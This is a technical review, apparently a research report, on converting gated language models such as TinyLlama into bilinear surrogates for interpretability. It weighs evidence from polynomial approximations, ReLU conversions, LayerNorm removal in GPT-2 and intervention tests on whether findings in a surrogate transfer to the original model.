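Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, tried the quadratic on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a model with SwiGLU layers. After fine-tuning on programming data, the model with its usual activation solved 61 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The quadratic version solved 31.7 per cent, while the ReLU version matched the baseline. When they instead replaced the softmax with quadratic functions, fine-tuning diverged and the models solved no problems. They called the losses from quadratic approximations "catastrophic". One of the lead authors had led the MPCFormer project, so the team knew the method well.

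This result is the most worrying for bilinear conversion, because it involves a gated model slightly larger than TinyLlama and a skill that might not be reflected in average loss. But MPCFormer's quadratic differs from a linear gate. Multiplying the quadratic by the up branch gives a cubic function of the input, which grows faster than the original layer. A linear gate creates large outputs where the original unit was off, but it doesn't increase the growth rate.

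The quadratic also matches SiLU poorly near zero. It outputs 0.5 at z = 0, where SiLU and z/2 both output 0. The table compares the errors under the assumptions used earlier for a single unit: independent pre-activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and no refitting.

| Replacement for SiLU | Squared error as a share of the unit's mean squared output |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 12% |
| z/2 (bilinear) | 30% |
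| 0.125z² + 0.25z + 0.5 | 69% |

Whether the quadratic or z/2 is closer to SiLU depends on how widely the pre-activations spread. At a standard deviation of 3, the quadratic is closer. ReLU is the smallest change in either case, which fits the easy recovery of ReLU models. The HumanEval result therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't repair every simple polynomial replacement in a SwiGLU model, not that a linear gate would fail.

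### Keeping activations in range

In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) built polynomial language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 32 layers, more than ten times the size of earlier ones. They first trained a model with a new form of attention that polynomials can approximate more easily. They noted that polynomial networks tend to become less stable as they grow. To control this, they trained the model further with a penalty on the largest inputs to each non-polynomial function. They then replaced these functions with polynomials, which had to be accurate only over the reduced range.

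The same penalty could prepare a SwiGLU model for conversion. If training held every gate pre-activation between −0.5 and 0.5, the part of each unit's output that conversion drops would stay below a quarter of the part it keeps. Before removing the nonlinearity, a researcher could measure how much the restriction had degraded the model. Lowering β, by contrast, changes the function and its effective input range at the same time. Neither approach guarantees that the original weights can adapt with little training.

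Zimerman and colleagues trained their main models from scratch, so their result shows that large polynomial models can be stable but leaves open whether existing models can be converted with little training. They also proposed starting from pretrained attention weights and briefly fine-tuning them, which would avoid most of the retraining.

### Closer approximations in recent work

Much of the later work on private inference uses closer approximations instead of retraining a model around a crude one. *Comet* (2025) contrasts MPCFormer, which needs distillation, with Puma, whose more precise polynomials nearly match normal accuracy without fine-tuning. Other systems divide the input range into three or four segments with a separate polynomial for each, according to *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025). That paper also warns that approximations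 can weaken the safety behaviour of aligned models. Anyone who converts a chat model should therefore test its refusals separately.

*SPA* (2026) approximates the SiLU and GELU branches of gated SwiGLU and GeGLU layers. It uses the symmetry discussed earlier, which amounts to keeping z/2 exactly and approximating the even remainder with a polynomial. Bilinear conversion discards this remainder. *FESC* uses a polynomial only for inputs between two thresholds and handles larger ones through comparisons, which avoids the runaway growth of a single quadratic.

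Work on private inference also covers larger gated models. *FuseFSS* (2026) tests the SiLU computation of LLaMA-7B and keeps an earlier system's numerical specification, so its speed gains don't come from a coarser approximation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) uses arithmetic circuits for SiLU.

Replacing a model's activation function with a close approximation can preserve the model almost perfectly without training. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) replaced GELU in all 12 layers of GPT-2, which raised perplexity by 0.22 per cent, or about 0.002 nats. Converting TinyLlama to bilinear form left a gap of about 0.05 nats, even after training on 400 million tokens. But a close approximation also keeps the curvature that prevents an exact eigenvector decomposition, so its success is weak evidence of how well a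 model tolerates a linear gate.

### Why a ReLU conversion is easier

Unlike a linear gate, ReLU can still switch a hidden unit off. The ReLU studies therefore show that large models can adapt to a change in how their gates switch units off, but not that they can work without this ability.

The number of zeros indicates how often this matters. After Mirzadeh and colleagues' swap, an average of 62 per cent of the hidden units' outputs in Llama were zero because their pre-activations were negative, compared with 94 per cent in Falcon. Fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of pre-activations, so most gate pre-activations in the original Llama were probably negative too. If the distribution is roughly normal, its mean is about 0.3 standard deviations below zero. With a standard deviation of 1, this case falls between the two in the previous section, where the best linear gate captured 82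 and 54 per cent of a unit's mean squared output.

Falcon would be a much worse candidate for a linear activation. Its pre-activations are almost always negative, and removing the nonlinearity from an ungated MLP like Falcon's leaves a purely linear map, as *AERO* (2024) points out. A gated layer would still multiply its branches together.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the stable pre-activations might mean that the network's behaviour hadn't changed. A stable overall distribution is weak evidence about mechanisms, because individual units can come to respond to different inputs without altering it. The benchmark scores don't show whether the mechanisms changed either, because they only measure performance.

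A ReLU-gated model might still be a useful intermediate surrogate. Each of its hidden units outputs (g·x)(u·x) when g·x is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, the active units therefore form a bilinear layer, and an analyst could compute its interaction matrix. That matrix describes the layer only while the same units stay active, so it isn't a substitute for a single matrix that covers all inputs. In sparse models such as ProSparse, each matrix would include only about a tenth of the units.

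Converting only some layers could also reduce the damage. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* trains a simple classifier to choose, for each token, between a full MLP layer and a linear replacement. Many tokens can use the linear replacement with almost no increase in perplexity, and the choice depends more on context than on the token itself. In four layers, removing the nonlinearity improved performance. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) similarly uses a linear approximation only over the range where most of an activation function's inputs fall. If gated models behave the same way, the damage from bilinear conversion would be concentrated in certain layers and contexts. Someone studying a circuit in three layers could convert only those three.

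### A rough budget for a 7-billion-parameter model

The ReLU conversions of 7-billion-parameter models used 30 to 150 billion tokens, or 60 to 300 times as many as the longest TinyLlama run. Song, Han and colleagues trained their 7B models on eight A100 graphics cards for about ten days, or about 1,920 GPU-hours. They trained their 13B models on 32 cards for 20 to 30 days, or 15,000 to 23,000 GPU-hours. The table scales the 7B figure to other token counts, assuming the same training speed.

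| Tokens | Basis for the estimate | A100 GPU-hours for a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | October TinyLlama conversion | 22 |
| 34.6 billion | ProSparse-7B | 1,920 |
| 150 billion | Turbo Sparse | 8,300 |

Distillation would add about a third to these figures, because the original model must also process every token.

The lower end may be enough for predicting ordinary text. TinyLlama came close to its control with 400 million tokens, and the ReLU models regained most of their accuracy early. The larger ReLU budgets were partly meant to increase sparsity, which bilinear conversion doesn't need. Training LLaMA2-7B with plain ReLU on 89.1 billion tokens instead of 34.6 billion raised its average score by only 0.1 points.

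Preserving particular skills could take much more training. Switching to a linear gate changes the model more than switching to ReLU, and the largest performance drops in these studies include those in programming and arithmetic. The BERT results suggest that ordinary training becomes less reliable in deeper models, and that matching the original model layer by layer may matter more than training on more tokens.

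A gradual schedule may also help. When Song, Han and colleagues used a constant sparsity penalty instead of a rising one, their 7B model scored 2.1 points lower with the same number of tokens and nearly the same sparsity, and their 13B model also scored 2.1 points lower. They didn't test changing the gate function itself gradually, and for TinyLlama the gradual and immediate changes tied.

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 400, so a short pilot makes sense before committing thousands of GPU-hours. A few hundred million tokens would be enough to compare ordinary fine-tuning with layer-wise distillation on the same model. Tracking GSM8K and HumanEval alongside the loss gap would show whether math and coding skills recover with the rest of the model.

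## Evidence on whether a converted model keeps the original's mechanisms

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warned in the appendix on their June 2024 conversion of TinyLlama that bilinear tuning "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict". They thought people should ideally use the bilinear model as well as study it, so that findings would not have to transfer to the original. No published work appears to have compared the circuits of a converted gated model with those of its original. Apart from the attacks on an image classifier that Belrose and Rigg built from a polynomial fit, described earlier, the evidence comes from other ways of altering trained networks.

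### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The best reason to expect transfer is that fine-tuning starts from the original's weights. At the first step, the surrogate has the same embeddings and attention layers as the original, and each of its hidden units has a counterpart with the same gate, up and output weights. Two separately trained networks have no such correspondence. Fine-tuning also uses at most 0.017 per cent as many tokens as TinyLlama's pretraining, and the learning rate in June was only 3 × 10⁻⁶. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities instead of creating new ones, and that the weights stay close to their pretrained values.

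The low learning rate does not by itself show that the weights changed little. AdamW, the optimiser in the June experiment, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update. The 105-million-token run made about 25,600 updates, so a weight that always moved in the same direction could change by 0.077. That would be a large change, since individual weights in a model of this size are typically a few hundredths. The real changes were probably much smaller, because updates in opposite directions cancel, but neither TinyLlama paper reports them.

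The studies in that review also compared models with the same architecture. Conversion changes the function that every hidden unit computes, so some reorganisation is hard to avoid. If a SwiGLU unit relied on its gate closing, for example, the surrogate must use other units to cancel the unwanted output or do the computation elsewhere.

Some findings about the original model will probably transfer better than others. Mechanisms that work mainly through the even part of the original layers could survive with small corrections, while those that depend on gates closing would have to be rebuilt or would be lost. Nobody has tested this prediction on a bilinear surrogate, but experiments that removed a different nonlinearity from GPT-2 give it some support.

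### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which is related to RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. The division makes each component's effect depend on all the other components. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. Doing this everywhere at once irreparably damaged the model, so he changed one part at a time while fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens.

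Heimersheim's best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for a control with the same learning-rate schedule. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the gap was 0.050 nats. The experiment resembles the TinyLlama conversion in purpose, token count and loss gap. Heimersheim wrote that he didn't know whether findings about the new model would transfer to GPT-2, though he took the successful transfer of other techniques as a hopeful sign.

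*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the models' internals. The controls had the same number of updates and learning-rate schedule. On OpenWebText, the gap to the control was 0.067 nats for the smallest model and 0.014 to 0.025 for the others. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, whereas TinyLlama's was still shrinking when training stopped.

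The table shows their main internal measurements. A dash means that they gave no figure for the control.

| Measurement | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of direct logit attribution | 49% | 58% | 0% |
| Loss increase when confidence neurons are fixed at their average | Clear | Smaller | None |
| Peak length of the first token's vector | About 3,600 | About 3,600 | 300 to 500 |
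| Attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention | 55.3% | – | 45.3% |
| Average entropy of predictions | 2.86 | – | 2.53 |
| Calibration error | 0.019 | – | 0.034 |

(The paper prints the original's calibration error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows that a zero too many has slipped in.)

Confidence neurons are the clearest case of a mechanism that didn't survive. These hidden units in the last MLP layer hardly affect which word the model prefers. They write a large vector that increases the final LayerNorm's divisor, which shrinks the scores of all words and makes the prediction less confident. Baroni and colleagues looked for units with a large weight norm and a nearly uniform effect on all word scores, and found the same three in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Fixing each unit at its average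 activation raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

An analyst who studied only the altered model would correctly conclude that these units do nothing there, but would be wrong to conclude the same about GPT-2. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the error, because the same units met the search criteria in every model. Studying a bilinear surrogate could lead to the same mistake if a unit kept its weights but its function in the original model had depended on the gate closing.

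The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, prediction entropy fell and the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, nearly doubled. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling the confidence neurons caused only part of this. Bilinear conversion leaves the final RMSNorm in place, so it doesn't directly disable confidence neurons.

The confidence neurons also had less effect in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning had changed the mechanism even with LayerNorm intact. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to their training settings. Their peak learning rate for this model was 200 times the June rate for TinyLlama, but they made only 500 updates. A weight could have changed by only about 0.2 even if every update had moved it in the same direction, compared with 0.37 in TinyLlama's 500-million-token run. We therefore can't assume that the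 bilinear conversion changed the model less.

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the first token's vector grows to nearly ten times the length of the others. Earlier research identified this as a key mechanism behind attention sinks, where many heads direct much of their attention to the first token. In the models without LayerNorm, the long vector disappeared, but the share of heads with a sink fell by only ten percentage points. Sinks can therefore persist without their supposed cause, so an explanation of them in the altered model might be false for the original.

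Baroni and colleagues had stabilised the removal by adding a training penalty for differences in vector length. They also saw the first-token change without the penalty, but a stabilising measure like this can alter what a researcher wants to study. A penalty on large gate pre-activations, as in the polynomial models described earlier, would carry the same risk.

### What stayed the same

One comparison suggests that a converted model keeps the original's mechanisms. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients, which is much faster. Baroni and colleagues applied both to 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two named people receives something. Across the layers, attribution patching gave very similar results for the original model,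 the control and the model without LayerNorm.

The information needed for this task therefore seems to pass through much the same places in all three models. But the test patched the whole vector passed from one block to the next, not single heads or hidden units, so the layers could have processed the information differently without changing the result.

The estimates from attribution patching were no more accurate without LayerNorm, although interpretability researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing much of the error. A bilinear layer at least makes the error easy to calculate. If patching changes a layer's input from x to x + d, the output along r changes by

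2xᵀQd + dᵀQd

and the gradient supplies only the first term. The second follows directly from the interaction matrix. For the model as a whole, the softmax and normalisation still add errors of their own.

Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This technique estimates how much a component directly raises the score of a word, and it treats the final LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. Its average error fell from about half the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small to zero in the model without LayerNorm. But each error compares an estimate with the true effect in the same model. Baroni and colleagues did not report whether a given attention head had the same direct effect in both models, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the original's mechanisms were kept. They advise that the altered models can stand in for GPT-2 because the internals are similar,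 but only with caution because the similarity isn't exact.

### From GPT-2 to gated models

GPT-2 has ungated MLP layers, which limits what these results show about Llama or Qwen. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13, so a change in the input of a GPT-2 MLP produces at most a proportional change in its output. A gated layer multiplies two functions of the input, so its slope has no upper limit and its output can grow with the square of the input. Normalisation limits this growth, so removing normalisation from a gated model could be harder than in GPT-2 and could change the internals in other ways.

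This objection is weaker for SwiGLU-to-bilinear conversion, because both layers multiply two branches and the converted model keeps its RMSNorm. In both layers, the sign of the up branch also decides whether a unit adds or subtracts its output vector, so one unit can represent two mutually exclusive features. The GELU units in GPT-2 can barely subtract anything, since GELU's lowest value is −0.17.

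In another respect, removing LayerNorm is a milder change than replacing the gate function. Heimersheim noted that the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by in GPT-2 varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at markers that separate texts. A constant can therefore replace it well almost everywhere, and the largest internal change appeared at the first token, as expected. No constant can replace a gate function as well, because SiLU divided by its input ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the gate opens. If the milder change could disable a known mechanism while raising the loss by a few hundredths of a nat, a similar loss gap for TinyLlama doesn't show that its mechanisms survived.

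### Surrogates that diverge on unfamiliar inputs

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats on The Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three sequences out of about 10,000 caused the high average. They contained characters that don't occur in OpenWebText, such as the form feed that starts a new page, and the loss on some tokens reached 5 million nats. Without such sequences, the gap to the control was only 0.017 nats.

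A bilinear surrogate probably wouldn't fail so badly, because RMSNorm limits the size of each layer's input. But the TinyLlama experiments measured loss only on FineWeb, so they couldn't have detected smaller failures on other kinds of text.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem in two-layer transformers they trained on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The original models did this perfectly on familiar patterns, almost perfectly on new ones, and about 75 per cent of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

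Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine how much each position draws on the others. In one simplification, they projected these vectors onto a few main directions computed from 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but deviated considerably on new ones. With eight, it failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The simplified vectors preserved whether a depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new cases.

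Another simplification gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position, which requires no data to compute. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Predictions based on it would therefore have overestimated the original's performance, whereas the projected version would have led to underestimates.

The pattern also appeared in four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and found that agreement with the original was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, and smaller for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy earlier text reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement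 was no lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

These simplifications changed attention, one part at a time and without retraining, so the percentages don't carry over to bilinear conversion. Both directions of error are still relevant, because conversion resembles each simplification in one way. Setting β to 0 at fixed weights needs no data, like the single-position rule, but retraining then fits the surrogate to a particular body of text, like the projection. We therefore can't say in advance whether a surrogate will handle unfamiliar inputs better or worse than the original. More varied training text would probably help, though Friedman and colleagues point out that a simplification can still miss a weakly represented feature that matters only in rare cases.

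Researchers often interpret a model to understand such rare cases. If they want to know how a chat model will respond to an unusual manipulation, the surrogate's agreement with the original on ordinary web pages is poor evidence that it will respond the same way.

### Circuits before and after training

Other researchers have compared circuits directly, though in models whose activation functions stayed the same. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) represents a circuit as a graph whose edges connect components of the model. It scores each edge by its influence on the predictions, keeps the top 5 per cent, and compares the graphs before and after fine-tuning on a task. The added and deleted edges were concentrated in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The earlier work that Minder and colleagues review also found little change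 in the early layers, but it found the most change in the top layers.

Conversion may not follow this pattern, in which case findings about early layers would not necessarily be the safest to transfer. A model learning a new task can often reuse what its early layers already compute, whereas conversion disturbs every MLP layer, including the first. The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. It keeps a fixed share of edges, so an unchanged edge can drop out of the circuit when others become stronger.

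A graph of this kind also leaves out what happens inside an MLP layer. After conversion, layer 7 might receive information from the same attention heads and pass it to the same later layers, but combine its inputs differently. The graph would look unchanged, even though the converted layer's eigenvectors would not correctly describe the original. Bilinear analysis is meant to reveal the interactions inside the layer, and even perfect agreement between circuit graphs would not show whether conversion preserved them.

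*Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares the internal circuits of teacher models with those of smaller students distilled from them. The students' circuits were organised differently, which affected how robust the mechanisms were. The paper found consistent patterns of this kind in more than one model family. Matching a teacher's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a student uses the same mechanisms.

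A bilinear surrogate has as many parameters as the original and starts from the same weights, so it doesn't have to find more compact solutions, as a smaller student does. But it lacks the original's gate function, so it also needs different solutions. We can't tell from the distillation results which of these differences matters more.

To prevent such reorganisation, *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that aligns components of the student with the relevant circuit in the teacher. The resulting students used mechanisms closer to the teacher's and outperformed students trained on the teacher's outputs alone. Such alignment should be easier in bilinear conversion, because every component of the surrogate has an obvious counterpart in the original.

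The method requires a known circuit in the teacher, and a researcher who already knows the circuit has less need of a surrogate. Aligning the known circuits might also preserve the unknown ones, but this is a guess.

### Could the conversion text appear as a finding?

Fine-tuning can also add structure the original lacked. Minder and colleagues examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on narrow data to give it an unusual property, such as false beliefs about baking or a fondness for cats. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 unrelated texts, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

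An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these words, along with text generated by adding the difference to the model's activations. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models after at most five exchanges with them. Without the activation differences, it identified the general subject for only 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

The trace left by fine-tuning is a nearly constant shift in the activations. Minder and colleagues argue that such a shift lowers the training loss when every text in the dataset has the same subject. In three models, they replaced the shifted component with its value before fine-tuning. As expected, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning data. It also lowered the loss on general text in two of the models.

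In a bilinear surrogate, a shift like this would affect the analysis in a predictable way. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every input of a layer, the output along r changes from xᵀQx to

xᵀQx + 2δᵀQx + δᵀQδ

The middle term adds a linear response to every direction that interacts with δ. If an analyst ranks eigenvectors by their contribution on real text, some might therefore rank highly only because of the conversion data.

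TinyLlama is unlikely to show an obvious case of this, because FineWeb covers a wide range of subjects. Minder and colleagues found that broad fine-tuning of the kind used for chat models left few or no detectable traces, while fine-tuning on one professional field left partial ones. Adding one general text for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

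The June conversion may have left fainter traces in the surrogate. It used only web pages of similar length, so the surrogate might have shifted towards that format. A method that searches for words related to a subject could miss such a shift.

The danger is greater for someone who converts a chat model and tries to preserve a particular behaviour. Suppose a researcher studying how a model refuses harmful requests fine-tunes the surrogate mostly on refusals. Any trace left by the fine-tuning would then concern the behaviour under study, and the surrogate might seem to have a strong refusal mechanism that the original implements differently or more weakly. Mixing in ordinary conversations would reduce the risk, but in some of Minder and colleagues' experiments it also made the model worse at learning the intended content.

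Using a small conversion dataset does little to prevent it from leaving traces in the surrogate's activations. Minder and colleagues also compared some narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their base models, which had no chat training. The agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before, even though the difference now included all of the chat training. The last and narrowest stage of training dominated the activations even though it was small. Comparing the surrogate with its fine-tuned control would help identify traces of the conversion data.

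### Using the converted model instead of the original

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg would prefer to deploy the converted model itself. Users would then interact with the same model that researchers had analysed. The researchers could still misinterpret it, but they wouldn't have to show that the original worked in the same way.

The most obvious drawback of conversion is worse predictions. Heimersheim estimated that a loss gap of 0.05 nats in GPT-2 small was equivalent to cutting the model from 117 to 93 million parameters for the same training compute, and he didn't expect commercial developers to accept that. The same gap is equivalent to removing a larger share of a larger model's parameters, because each additional parameter improves the model less. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the share is about a third according to the Chinchilla scaling law, a published formula that relates loss to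 model size and data, if the amount of data is held fixed. This is only a rough guide to TinyLlama, which had far more training data for its size than the models used to fit the formula. Still, it shows why a developer may care about a gap that an interpretability researcher considers negligible.

Deploying a converted chat model also adds work. Because it is a new product, its developer would have to repeat every test of its abilities and safety behaviour, and convert the original again after each update. Outside auditors can't deploy a converted model, because they can't replace the one a company offers its customers. Deploying a converted model also wouldn't help explain an incident that the original has already caused.

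In return, the developer would get MLP layers that are easier to analyse. But the loss of quality is certain, and nobody has yet produced the hoped-for explanations at a useful scale.

There is a case for not aiming at frontier models. Heimersheim mainly wanted to fully understand the mechanisms of any capable language model, and he regarded transfer to the models people use as a bonus. From this point of view, a bilinear TinyLlama is worth studying whether or not it works like the original. Researchers could use it to learn how training data and architecture give rise to particular algorithms, and to practise on a model that would be easier to analyse than a SwiGLU model of the same ability.

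Bilinear models might also suit narrow tasks where reliability matters more than breadth, such as controlling part of a power grid. A developer might accept a somewhat higher loss there if the model's decisions were easier to check. But neither this use nor basic research requires a model converted from SwiGLU. Training a bilinear model from scratch would avoid leftovers from the old architecture, so the main advantage of conversion would be that it takes less compute.

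## How to test a surrogate's findings on the original model

Researchers who want to attribute a surrogate's mechanism to the original model have to test it there. The most direct test is an intervention, which changes something inside the original and checks whether its output changes as the surrogate's weights predict. Other tests swap layers between the two models, learn a translation between their activations, or repeat the conversion. Researchers have tried several of these tests on other kinds of surrogate.

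### Predicting the effect of an intervention

For a bilinear layer, the patching formula from the previous section gives exact predictions. If the interaction matrix Q for an output direction r has an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, adding a·v to the layer's input x changes the output along r by

2aλ(v·x) + a²λ

In the surrogate, removing the component of x along v subtracts λ(v·x)² from the output along r. To test the finding, a researcher removes the same component from the input of the corresponding layer in the original model and compares the measured change along r with the predicted one. The researcher should remove the component after the RMSNorm, which would otherwise rescale the altered input.

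A claim that two input features s and n interact needs four runs of the original layer f: on x alone, with s added, with n added, and with both. The researcher then computes

r·[f(x + s + n) − f(x + s) − f(x + n) + f(x)]

The separate effects of s and n cancel out, so only their interaction remains. In a bilinear layer the result is 2sᵀQn for every x, but in a SwiGLU layer it depends on x, sometimes strongly. For the two-input unit from earlier sections, with s = (1, 0) and n = (0, 1), the bilinear version gives 5 everywhere, while the SwiGLU version gives 5.35 at x = (0, 0) and −0.35 at x = (−1, −1). A researcher who measured only the first point would report an excellent match, so the test has to cover many inputs from real text.

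The closest precedent is *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers built "replacement models" for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparsely active features that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. They trained it to reproduce the MLP outputs, but pointed out that even a perfect fit on the training text wouldn't guarantee that it used the same mechanisms as the original model.

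To test the mechanisms, they first made the two models agree exactly on a prompt by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and adding the transcoder's errors back as constants. Then they perturbed both models in the same way and compared the changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the effect became unreliable sooner than its direction. Larger transcoders reproduced the activations better but predicted the direction of the changes slightly worse.

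In another test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in their circuit graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The graphs' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs were therefore good at identifying which connections mattered, but not at predicting exact results. For example, when Claude was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 made it answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

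A direction that passes an intervention test has the predicted causal effect in the original model for the inputs and strengths tested, but the model may not normally rely on it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their usual values to change the output, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect. Someone testing a finding from a bilinear surrogate should choose the layer and strength in advance.

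Some predictions also succeed almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues note that when attention is frozen, one feature's direct effect on the next is nearly guaranteed by construction, so only effects further along the chain are informative. The same applies to a bilinear surrogate. If r raises the score of "good" in the surrogate, adding r to the original's activations will probably raise it too, because both models started with the same output weights. It is more informative to test whether s and n together make the original layer produce r.

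### Choosing a baseline

Any large enough change disturbs a network, so the predicted direction has to outperform other directions of the same length. Random directions are the simplest baseline, but they are easy to beat. In TinyLlama's 2,048-dimensional vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a random change barely affects any particular feature. Ameisen and colleagues warn that random directions may also fall where a model is relatively inactive. They considered changes to earlier features the most realistic perturbations.

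Pearce and colleagues used a stricter baseline for the image-classifier attacks mentioned earlier. They built masks from eigenvectors, added them to the images, and then repeated the test with each mask's values shuffled. Shuffling keeps a mask's overall strength but destroys its pattern. The intact masks lowered accuracy much more than the shuffled ones.

Eigenvectors for different outputs can overlap, so a change along one can activate several. To avoid this, they used the pseudoinverse of a matrix containing the top ten eigenvectors. For each eigenvector, the pseudoinverse gives a direction that activates it and none of the other nine. A language model has far more outputs, so a researcher should use the same construction or at least check which other outputs an intervention affects. A good baseline for a language model would use other feature directions from the same layer that vary about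 as much on real text as the one being tested.

### Swapping one layer

Layer swapping tests a whole layer at once. The researcher replaces one MLP layer in the original model with the surrogate's version, then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions of the modified and unmodified models. The researcher should measure this separately on ordinary text and on text that triggers the behaviour under study.

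Two further swaps make the result easier to interpret. Replacing the layer's output with its average shows how much damage comes from losing the layer. Inserting the same layer from the fine-tuned control shows how much damage comes from the new training data rather than from conversion. The surrogate layer passes if it does little more damage than the control's layer and far less than the average.

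A good fit to the layer's outputs can't replace this test, as Whipp's swaps showed. Errors also accumulate when several layers change together. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, but when they replaced all the MLP layers, the model's most likely next word matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Agreement would be higher on easier text, because they had chosen prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. If a finding spans three layers, the researcher should therefore swap all three together as well as one by one.

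Passing this test shows that the surrogate's layer can do the original layer's job on the inputs it normally receives, but the result doesn't cover inputs outside the test text. Failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have changed the directions that layers use to pass information to each other. For example, the surrogate's layer might detect negation correctly but read it from a slightly different direction than the one the original's earlier layers write to.

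Swapping the same layer between the surrogate and the original, in both directions, can show whether conversion moved a computation. Suppose layer 9 flips sentiment in the surrogate, but an attention layer flips it in the original. Inserting the original's layer 9 into the surrogate would remove the flip. Inserting the surrogate's layer 9 into the original might apply the flip twice and make positive words too likely. If both models flip sentiment in layer 9, neither swap should have much effect.

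### Translating between two models

If the two models use different directions for the same feature, a learned map can translate between them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, which makes circuits small enough to trace by hand. Such models are very inefficient, so the team also wanted to use them to explain ordinary dense models.

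They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a linear decoder, which turns them back. The training objective adds two terms to ordinary next-token prediction. The first penalises errors when a bridge predicts one model's activations from the other's. The second pushes the predictions of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other, towards those of the dense model.

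Gao and colleagues reported two interventions, both on a four-layer dense model that predicts Python code. In the first, they found a value in the sparse model that indicates whether a string began with a single or double quote. On a prompt with a double quote, they changed this value to resemble the single-quote case and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

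The second intervention concerned whether a line should end in a colon, as "while True" does but "return True" does not. A change in the sparse model again moved the dense model in the predicted direction, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both values by hand, and the tasks are simple. The results show that a bridge can carry an intervention from a surrogate to its original, but they don't show how often this would work for findings picked at random.

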